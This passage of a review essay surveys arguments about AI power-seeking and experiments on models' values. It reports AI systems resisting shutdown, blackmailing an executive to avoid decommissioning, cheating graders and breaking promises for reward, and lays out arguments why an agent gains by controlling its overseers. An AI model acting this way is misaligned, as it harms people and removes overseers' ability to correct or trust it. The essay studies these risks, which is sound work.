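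Thorstad explains the theorem with an example from Turner and colleagues. An agent can enter the room on its left, enter the one on its right, or shut down, and it can never go back. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of two places or move between them. The left-hand room is similar, except that the agent can stay in only one of the two places. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself. Turner and colleagues describe what a position offers by listing, for each policy, how often the agent would visit every state from there on. If we can relabel the states so that one position's list contains another's, the first position offers at least as many options. Here the right-hand room offers more than the left, and both offer more than shutdown.

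They define the power of a state $s$ as the average, over the rewards $R$ that the agent might have, of how well it could do from there:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R$ is the discounted total reward an optimal policy would collect. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction in front stops the figure from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that for most reward functions, a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer. They also prove that moving towards the larger set of options tends to be optimal, provided the agent can't reach either set another way.

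Turner and colleagues use "most" in an unusual sense, to compare the ways of shuffling a set of rewards among the states. For any set of rewards, at least as many shuffles favour the position with more options as favour the one with fewer. In the small example with $n = 2$, the values 5, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. The 5 lands on shutdown in two of these and on one of the other outcomes in four, which gives 2/3 again. Any three different numbers would give the same answer, so we don't need to know how likely each reward function is.

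The theorem is correct, but it applies only to optimal agents that maximize a discounted sum of rewards, in environments with the right symmetries. It also isn't about people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that care about the distant future nearly as much as the present will tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

### When is one position more powerful than another?

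Tarsney tries to keep what is right about the idea while assuming less. He models an agent that maximises expected utility as it moves through a decision tree. Some forks in the tree are the agent's choices, others are settled by chance, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome, so we can describe any position in the tree by the set of lotteries available from it.

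He represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution is symmetric, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is. It is regular, so it rules out no region of possible utility functions. And it gives zero probability to the agent valuing every outcome equally, since such an agent would have no goals. He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent of one another.

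A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. A ranking must meet the definition for every distribution that satisfies Tarsney's conditions. He compares positions in four ways and gets a different answer for each.

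| What the more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and some more | More often than the other, but not always |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve on each in any direction | Always |
| The same as in the first row, but only after we relabel the outcomes | At least as often as the other |
| The same as in the second row, but only after we relabel the outcomes | More often than the other, but not always |

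Survival roughly fits the first row, since a living agent could do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died. So does free information, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power may fit the second row. If they do, an agent would run at least a small risk to gain them. Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit either row, because nearly everything an agent does closes off some possibility.

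He also proves that no notion of power could rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can triple the chance of any single outcome, so that outcome has a probability of 3/12 and the rest have 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers to rule out the disaster, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that cares only about a single prize prefers to boost the prize, which gives it 1/4 rather than 1/9. Tarsney's conditions allow distributions in which nearly all agents are easy to please and others in which nearly all are hard to please, so we can't say which position a random agent would choose without knowing something about its goals.

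The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No utility function ranks any position above that, and a position very close to it is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is more predictive for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power than for agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from having it and could lose a quiet life by trying. The thesis is therefore most informative about the case that worries people most, a superintelligence that nobody could stop. Even an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power might not pursue it if its prospects were already very good or the attempt required too great a sacrifice.

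In Tarsney's sense of power, one person can have power without others having less. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any toppings by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one of them has the power to choose only if the others lack the power to prevent it. An agent whose plans conflict with people's would be in that position.

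### Useful things that nobody bothers to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to Bostrom's inference. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the agent would have to give up, how likely the pursuit is to succeed and what else the agent could be doing. If an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gain control of the world's dairies would delay the milk.

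One reply is that gaining power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply depends on an assumption about the superintelligence's desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because a more capable agent could usually gain the same power faster and with less risk of failure, and both would matter to it on most goals.

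Gallow then asks what an agent called Sia would do if its desires were random. He lets Sia care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself, which seems realistic. In a single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. But he finds three biases.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the utility of each outcome has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If an act has only one possible result, its expected utility also has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If it has two equally likely results, the standard deviation is only $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$, because a good result and a bad one partly cancel out. When Sia has several acts to choose from, the one whose expected utility varies more is more often the best, and also more often the worst. This doesn't obviously favour power. An agent that upgrades its own mind can't be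 sure what it will choose afterwards, so the upgrade may leave more to chance.

Sia is also biased towards acts that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, it can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Sia is very likely to wait, for the same reason as the agent in the small example. Gallow warns that keeping choices open is different from staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and that it gets the same choice again each time it survives. The bias then favours playing roulette, but only because the safe option leaves Sia alive with nothing more to decide, which is not true of most ways of staying alive.

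We also can't infer from a bias towards later choices what Sia would do about people. People might switch it off, which would end its choices, but a world without them might offer fewer choices, since other people often give us decisions to make. Gallow adds that "more likely" can still mean very unlikely. Someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Tarsney responds to questions about the exact odds by saying that an even chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be enough to worry about. That is true, but Gallow's biases don't establish an even chance of anything so specific.

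Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's have another gap, because they need an account of what it is to promote a goal. Bostrom speaks of raising a goal's chances, but whether an action does that depends on what it is compared with. Owning an iron mine makes a million paperclips more likely than owning nothing does. But if acquiring the mine takes a month, spending that month bending wire might make them at least as likely.

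### From some power to catastrophic power

Thorstad breaks the thesis into claims of increasing strength. Goal Realization is the claim that some things would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. The argument for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that these agents are likely to pursue those things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

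Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are more sympathetic to the argument for catastrophe, accept that a state may similarly seek power without trying to destroy every rival, perhaps because it gives at least some weight to people in other countries.

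The usual informal argument for the strongest claim is that developers will deploy misaligned agents, and that these agents will want catastrophic amounts of power. An agent that likes green tea slightly too much counts as misaligned, so the argument needs agents that are very badly misaligned. Its defenders point to failures in training. One agent lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

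Thorstad expects some failures like these to continue, but he notes that many of the examples involve very simple systems and that none is nearly serious enough. He adds that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake, but like GPT-4o's refusal, this is better evidence of understanding than of motive. Still, he is right that the bucket example is very different from a bid for world power, and that the defenders have to explain the steps from one to the other.

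He has three objections to using Turner's theorem for this purpose. The simplest is that it supports the wrong conclusion. An agent can resist shutdown without trying to take over, even though any agent that was trying to take over would certainly resist shutdown. In Turner's sense, an agent seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales.

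Another objection concerns how the theorem counts outcomes. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move between but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the small example, if staying on leads to two outcomes and Dreamland to twenty, the agent's favourite is in Dreamland with probability 20/22, or about 91%. So either developers have an easy fix for dangerous AI, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are nearly the same and treat them as a single outcome. Thorstad favours the second answer, but if that is right, we can't conclude much from shutdown being a single state either.

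I think a defender can reply that most goals worth worrying about concern the outside world. A paperclip maximiser would much prefer a world full of paperclips to a world with none, but wouldn't care which of two flocks of imaginary sheep it got. It would therefore stay out of Dreamland however many states there were. But this reply assumes something about what agents want, and the theorem was supposed to work without such an assumption.

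Thorstad's last objection is that shuffling an agent's values is a poor guide to what the agent could easily have been like. He would mildly enjoy helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her, so he gives the two outcomes values of 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't just luck that he didn't become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list makes far more of the possible shuffles favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. That depends on which values his upbringing could have produced, and for an AI the equivalent of upbringing is training.

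### Does an agent have reason to keep its goal?

Gallow agrees with Bostrom about one item on the list, keeping one's desires unchanged. Suppose Sia can keep its desires and later choose between $a$ and $b$, or change them in a way that will make it choose $a$. The three possible outcomes are unchanged with $a$, unchanged with $b$, and changed with $a$. If we draw their utilities independently from one distribution, there is a 2/3 probability that Sia's favourite is one of the two in which its desires stay the same. The calculation is the same as in the small example, with $n = 2$. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that drops part of its goal because storing it uses more resources than it is worth, or one that has always wanted to become more compassionate.

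Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it has not yet failed when it abandons the goal, and the goal that then goes unachieved is no longer its own.

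A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the desire overnight and never finish. According to the paper, she isn't irrational if she doesn't press it, because on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic replies that she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and knows she must press the button to get one, but doesn't press it.

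Another participant puts the disagreement into symbols. Let $V_0$ be the goal an agent has now, $V_t$ the goal it will have at time $t$, and $s_t$ the state of the world at that time. The agent could try to maximise either of these sums:

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

An agent that maximises the sum on the left judges the future by its current goal, so it will usually protect that goal. An agent that maximises the sum on the right would readily swap its goal for one easier to satisfy. Southan replies that the paper assumes neither kind of agent and makes no prediction. It claims only that an agent would not be irrational to drop its goal.

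The critics have the stronger case about ordinary planning agents. Someone who wants a blue wall wants the wall to be blue, and has no special wish to be a person whose desires come true. Southan also concedes that preserving a goal usually helps achieve it. He finds it plausible that developers will build agents that protect their goals, since humans are roughly like that and current AI systems seem a little like it. The timing problem still shows that whether an agent preserves its goals depends on how it is designed to evaluate the future.

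### Why people would be in the way

Abstract results about power don't mention people, so the claim that people would be an obstacle needs its own argument. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a new superintelligence that cares about anything from a hundred to ten million strange things, and keeping people happy, alive and free isn't the best way to get any of them. Some of its preferences have no upper limit, so it can always use more resources. People might also switch it off, rewrite it, or build a second superintelligence that it would have to fight or share the universe with.

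The danger of a rival means the AI may have to act before it is ready. It would also prefer plans that are likely to work, which favours plans that leave few decisions to anybody else and fast plans, since they give less time for something to go wrong. Until it was safe from interference, it would hide what it was doing, place copies of itself where nobody would look and build factories that it alone controlled. Yudkowsky and Soares add that several superintelligences that had agreed to share resources would also want to keep newcomers out, so a balance between them wouldn't remove the motive.

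This partly answers Gallow, because it describes a situation in which power is worth the effort of getting it. The agent that fetches milk has no use for a galaxy, but an agent with many preferences can always use more resources if even one of those preferences is open-ended. The account also fits Tarsney's result about near-absolute power. But its conclusion depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's assumptions that the AI can win and that nothing it wants goes best with people flourishing. They say that dangerous strategies serve "almost" any goal, rather than every goal, because an AI that cares deeply about people is possible. How often training would produce such an AI is a separate question.

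Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, needs fewer assumptions. His argument is that the power to override an AI is a cost to nearly any goal it might have. In its simplest form, suppose an agent would achieve $X$ if left alone and only $Y$ if people stepped in, and that they step in with probability $q$. Its expected achievement is

$$X - q(X - Y)$$

If $X$ is 100, $Y$ is zero and $q$ is 5%, the chance of an override lowers the agent's expected score by 5 points. The chance of an override lowers the expected score whenever people might step in and the agent would do worse if they did. Clark therefore doesn't need to count possible goals. Stopping the agent halfway sets back any goal that takes time to achieve.

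The agent would not necessarily attack anyone. Clark lists several ways it could reduce how much human override hinders its goals. It could remove the people who can override it, influence them, make itself indispensable, or behave so well that they never want to step in. Its choice depends on how much each option would hinder its goals, and if every option would hinder them more than it helps, the agent will put up with the override.

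The argument also applies to some agents that care about people. An agent whose goal is human welfare has no reason to wipe out humanity, since that would destroy the thing it wants. But it could still gain by controlling its overseers, which would leave humanity well looked after but no longer in charge. Suppose 80 people out of eight billion can override the agent, and it counts everyone's welfare equally. Even if controlling those 80 ruined their lives, the loss would be one hundred-millionth of total human welfare, and the agent would go ahead if it expected the gain to others to be larger.

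Clark's argument assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled, so it sees nothing to gain from correction. An agent that suspects it has misunderstood its goal, or that it sometimes pursues the goal badly, has a reason to want oversight. If being overridden makes $Y$ larger than $X$, the loss in the formula becomes a gain. Clark accepts this and acknowledges that people dispute how common settled agents will be. His argument also doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences, which cannot rank some pairs of outcomes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building AI with such preferences so that it wouldn't resist shutdown.

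Clark concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". For example, many people would be slightly better off if their boss couldn't overrule them, but few of them do anything about it. Still, Clark's argument is a good reason not to feel safe merely because an AI has a harmless goal.

### Random goals and trained ones

Nobody plans to build an agent by picking its goals at random. Tarsney says he has given no reason to think actual goals will be anything like random, and that future agents may predictably dislike seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should think it as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as averse to it. But developers aren't in that position, because they can reward a model for accepting correction and would have no reason to reward it for hating correction.

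The small example shows how much this matters. Suppose training makes an agent willing to shut down with probability $t$, and otherwise leaves it with goals that might as well be random. The chance that it avoids shutdown is

$$(1-t)\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With $t = 0.9$, this is about 9% if ten outcomes are open and about 10% if a million are. With $t = 0.99$, it is about 1% in both cases. The figure therefore depends almost entirely on how well training works, which we can't learn from any of the theorems about random goals.

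In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to bring the mathematics closer to training. According to Clark, they showed that an agent that learns some goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This improves on arguments about a goal chosen from all possible goals, because it excludes goals that would have led to bad results in training. Clark notes that it is still a mathematical argument rather than an experiment, and that it assumes the agent learned one of the remaining goals and reasons from it.

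When training fails, the resulting goals probably won't be random either. A model trained on human writing may end up with goals close to those its developers wanted, including enough concern for people to make a takeover unattractive. But developers increasingly want agents that can finish long tasks without help, and an agent that lets people interrupt it finishes fewer of them. If its rewards don't distinguish between a bug in the code and a person asking it to stop, it could learn to work around both. Some models have already resisted shutdown in tests. Such experiments are a better guide to what training produces than a count of possible goals.

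## What do today's AI systems show about their values and motives?

A language model learns what people value from the same text it learns chemistry and French from. Some researchers conclude that the orthogonality thesis, even if it is true of hypothetical minds, doesn't describe the AI systems that developers build. Experiments on existing models can test this by measuring which values a model has picked up and checking whether those values still govern its behaviour when people are in the way of its goal.

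### Do language models escape the orthogonality thesis?

Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a mind that kept its values separate from its knowledge would never get anything done, because far too many things could happen next for any planner to examine them all. AI researchers call this the frame problem. Even a chess game, with about 30 possible moves at each of some 60 turns, could unfold in $30^{60}$ ways, or roughly $4 \times 10^{88}$. Animals cope because their values direct their attention, so that a hungry animal notices food and a frightened one notices a cracking twig. Language models acquire similar habits from human writing. At each step a model chooses a plausible continuation of the text so far, and most authors write what they expect readers to find acceptable. If someone asks for the best possible paperclip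 factory, Heylighen expects that the idea of feeding people into it will never come up.

He also argues that language models have no drives of their own. Living things must work to stay alive, and he traces all wanting back to that need. A model has no such need, and its goals come from whoever is using it. If a developer forced a single goal on a model, such as making paperclips, he thinks the frame problem would return, because nobody could list everything that might get in the way, from termites to sunspots.

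That last step is doubtful. AlphaGo had one fixed goal, and it avoided searching an unmanageable number of possibilities by learning which moves were worth considering. It needed no values beyond that goal to learn what was relevant. Heylighen can reply that Go is a tiny, closed world, but he would then have to show why an AI with a single goal couldn't learn what is relevant in a larger one.

Heylighen's argument about plausible continuations is better, but it depends on what people have written, and they have written a lot about blackmail, revenge and murderous robots. He allows that a model might get the idea of using human flesh from commentaries on Bostrom's paperclip example. He also imagines a model that tries to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the boss, and he expects safety training to prevent this.

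Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a more practical case in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). What they call a language agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and repeatedly uses a language model to decide what to do next. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by the end of the day the whole town was discussing its chances.

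Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents are easier to align because developers can state a goal in English instead of a formula. Developers wanted an older program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for raising the red brick's underside, but it flipped the brick over instead. A language agent can interpret an instruction to stack the bricks. People can also read its plans and stop it if they don't like them.

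They apply this to Carlsmith's estimate that, if general AI arrives, the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment is about 10%:

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.1$$

The factors are the probabilities that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that they gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and that this is a catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third factors by ten and halve the second, which lowers the total to about 0.05%. With smaller cuts they get 1.9%. They offer both figures as illustrations, and the size of each cut is a matter of judgement.

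Much depends on whether the language model inside the agent could have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought this unlikely to matter, because the model isn't told that its answers drive an agent and so has no reason to mislead anyone. That described the agents of 2023 reasonably well, but developers have since used reinforcement learning to train the models themselves on agents' tasks. As a result, some of an agent's aims may now lie in the network's connection strengths, where nobody can simply read them.

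### What models absorb from human writing

Language models learn a detailed picture of human morality. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined three small open models that had been through pre-training only. The study used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that each detect one feature in a network's internal activity. Each of six moral concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty, had its own probe, and each probe picked out a direction in that activity. The cosine of the angle between these directions would be 1 if the model had only a general sense that something was "moral", and 0 if it treated the concerns as unrelated. The average was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the models represented concerns such as care and fairness as distinct but related. Researchers have also found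 directions for emotions inside models.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked people and models to rate sentences about good and bad deeds. The moral ratings of three open models correlated with people's at between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. But moral judgement also affected ratings that shouldn't have depended on it, such as those for grammar. On a scale from −10 to 10, one model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically faultless sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to an equally correct sentence about paying for clean water. When the researchers reversed the moral signal inside the models, the grammar ratings became more accurate.

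This gives Heylighen some support, since a value had become entangled with an ordinary piece of knowledge. It also fits Thorstad's point that language models understand a good deal about morality. But it is little evidence about motive, because a model that rates a sentence about abandoned children lower might still not act to help such children.

Preferences are closer to motives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible states of the world to 23 models, two at a time, and asked which they would prefer. The options ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and a model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly and swapped the order of the options. They then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the answers, using the formula

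$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $P(x \succ y)$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$, $\mu$ is an outcome's average utility, $\sigma$ is how much that utility varies, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. If a model's answers were haphazard, no set of utilities would fit them well.

The fit improved as models grew larger. The largest models showed circular preferences, preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, in fewer than 1% of the triples that the researchers sampled. The content of the preferences was less reassuring, because some models valued their own existence above human well-being, and some were set against particular individuals. Mazeika and colleagues also showed that further training could bring a model's preferences closer to those of a citizens' assembly.

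The survey requires a one-letter answer, so a model can't indicate that it has no view. In the formula $U = G + wH$, the survey measures the weight on people that a model reports when its answer has no consequences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, give another reason for caution. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with a survey of about 95,000 people. Models' answers to subjective questions often changed when the wording did, and sometimes when the same question was repeated unchanged.

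The answers still varied around a stable centre, but that centre didn't match any human population. Most models were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. The models formed a narrow, rather idealised cluster, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to developers training models to be stable and controllable. Learning from human writing therefore doesn't give a model the values of an average human, and its values also depend on its later training.

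### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on a narrow task could greatly change the values it expresses. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without warning them. The training data contained no opinions about people. Yet when the researchers asked the model open-ended questions, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave malicious advice. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a chosen set of questions, while the original model never did.

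A control experiment suggests why. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad change didn't appear. The code was just as insecure, but writing it no longer betrayed the user's trust. In the original experiment, the model had apparently learned something about what sort of character writes insecure code for people who trust it, and it continued to act like that character on other subjects.

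This looks more like hostility for its own sake, with a negative $w$, than any other result on existing models. But the hostility was mostly in what the model said, and a model that says humans should be slaves may be playing a stock villain rather than planning anything. The experiment is also a problem for the claim that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. The model had absorbed human values along with its knowledge, but a little extra training changed the values it expressed while leaving it able to write code and hold a conversation. A developer who wanted a capable model with bad values could therefore start from an existing one.

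The same finding also offers some hope, because if bad habits spread from one area to another, good ones might too. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and call it a positive but minor update. They expect the effect to make fairly weak AIs more useful than they had thought, but doubt that it will matter much once AIs become dangerous.

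Training can also produce bad behavior by accident. In an experiment Anthropic published in November 2025, a model learned to cheat on the kind of coding tasks the company uses to train Claude. According to International Business Times UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do any of this.

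### Working for the grader

Cheating is one sign of a more general problem. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what a model does, and a model whose only goal is a high score can behave exactly like one that shares its developers' goals.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model cares about its developers' wishes or its score. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbook pages. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that cared about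 its developers' wishes would follow the leaders' preference in both cases, and one that cared about its score would follow the graders'.

The researchers used invented documents because a model whose instructions mention a grader may treat the task as a test. To check the method, they tried it on models they had trained to please one party, such as users. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

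They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. An early version broke its promise in 40% of runs when it believed graders rewarded finishing the task, and in 24% when it believed they rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one. The late version's reasoning often made the choice explicit.

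Tests with trivial choices of programming style gave similar results. During training, the grader's preferences generally gained influence relative to the preferences of users and OpenAI's leaders and the requirements of an invented European law. When the researchers set these other influences against one another, the balance changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, a version trained to cheat followed the grader far more than the original did. The average shift in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for that version, compared with 33 for the original.

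These versions of o3 had no safety training and were never released as products. Højmark and colleagues claim only to have measured behaviour on tasks like the ones they used, but they cite signs of the same tendency elsewhere. Monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found traces of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

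The measured behavior resembles indifference. The late version of o3 kept its promise when it expected honesty to score well and usually broke it otherwise, so the promise itself seems to have had little influence. In the formula, $G$ is the grader's approval and $w$ is close to zero. Such a model would treat people well as long as a competent grader was scoring it. A model that pursued high scores only to protect some other goal would have no reason to keep behaving well once graders lost their power over it.

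Further training may not fix this, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets the same reward as one that shares the developers' aims. Correcting a model each time it misbehaves could just teach it more about what graders like.

### Blackmail in a made-up company

The best-known evidence about how AI systems behave comes from experiments that Anthropic ran in 2025. Anthropic placed a model in a simulated company, where it read emails saying that it would soon be shut down and that an executive was having an affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of tests, and that models from other developers behaved similarly. In other scenarios, models could leak company secrets or let somebody die.

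The scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had designed them to make harmful choices tempting. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team who said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people" when talking to policymakers. Anthropic's 2025 report offers some evidence that the models were not just playing along with a fiction they had seen through. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in under 7% of those in which it stated that it was a test. A model's stated beliefs may not be its real ones, but a model that was only playing along should have blackmailed more often in the runs it called a test.

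The models' reasoning resembles hostility towards an opponent. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigned to serve American interests reasoned that it couldn't do so after being decommissioned, and so should use the affair as leverage. It had nothing else against the man. It recognised that this could be considered blackmail, called it an ethical grey area, and went ahead. Omohundro attributed the same argument to his chess robot.

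Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, don't think that anything in training had rewarded blackmail. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats without tools. That training didn't generalize well enough to a scenario in which the model acted alone in a company, and the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing. It treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

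If this is right, the models did what Heylighen says language models do, and continued the text plausibly. It is fairly plausible that an AI in a thriller would use a compromising email it found just before its shutdown. This explanation makes the behaviour easier to fix, but blackmail would harm an executive just as much if the model were playing a part.

### Does better behaviour carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to fix this misbehavior. They measured Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior across three kinds of fictional dilemma, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage a rival's research or frame somebody for a crime.

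| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of chats advising users on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most surprising because the model only gave advice in those chats, to a user facing a dilemma, yet what it learned carried over to cases where the model itself had to act. The chats also used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the large set of examples. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

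Training on cases like the test worked on the test but not on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, where the advice-trained model did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. This is fairly weak evidence about Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because they had been trained on similar scenarios.

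Training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs behaving well, also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories involved blackmail, and many described an AI calmly handling an awkward conversation. The improvement from this sort of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that absorbed values are only superficial. However, Kutasov and colleagues tested this mainly with reinforcement learning that itself rewarded harmless behaviour.

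They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded, the problem that Højmark and colleagues measured. Trained models also gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they hadn't fully adopted the character. Kutasov and colleagues also accept that Claude might still take harmful action on its own in situations their tests don't cover. Teaching a model reasons seems to generalize better than teaching it answers, but nobody yet knows how far.

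### Refusing to stop

Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran a simpler test in 2025. It gave models easy maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs where it was told to allow it, and much more often when it wasn't given that instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, attributed this apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions. The models had been told to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, but not which instruction took priority. When the two researchers made it clear that the shutdown did, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later tested more models and found that some still interfered with the shutdown despite explicit instructions not to, in some set-ups as much as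 97% of the time.

Ambiguity therefore explains some of the results, but perhaps not all. The remaining cases look more like a drive to finish the task than a wish to survive, since the shutdown would have interrupted the models in the middle of a job. Nobody was at risk of being hurt, so the experiment can't show how much weight the models would have given to people. It does show that a dull goal can be enough to make a model get around an instruction to stop.

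### Incidents on real systems

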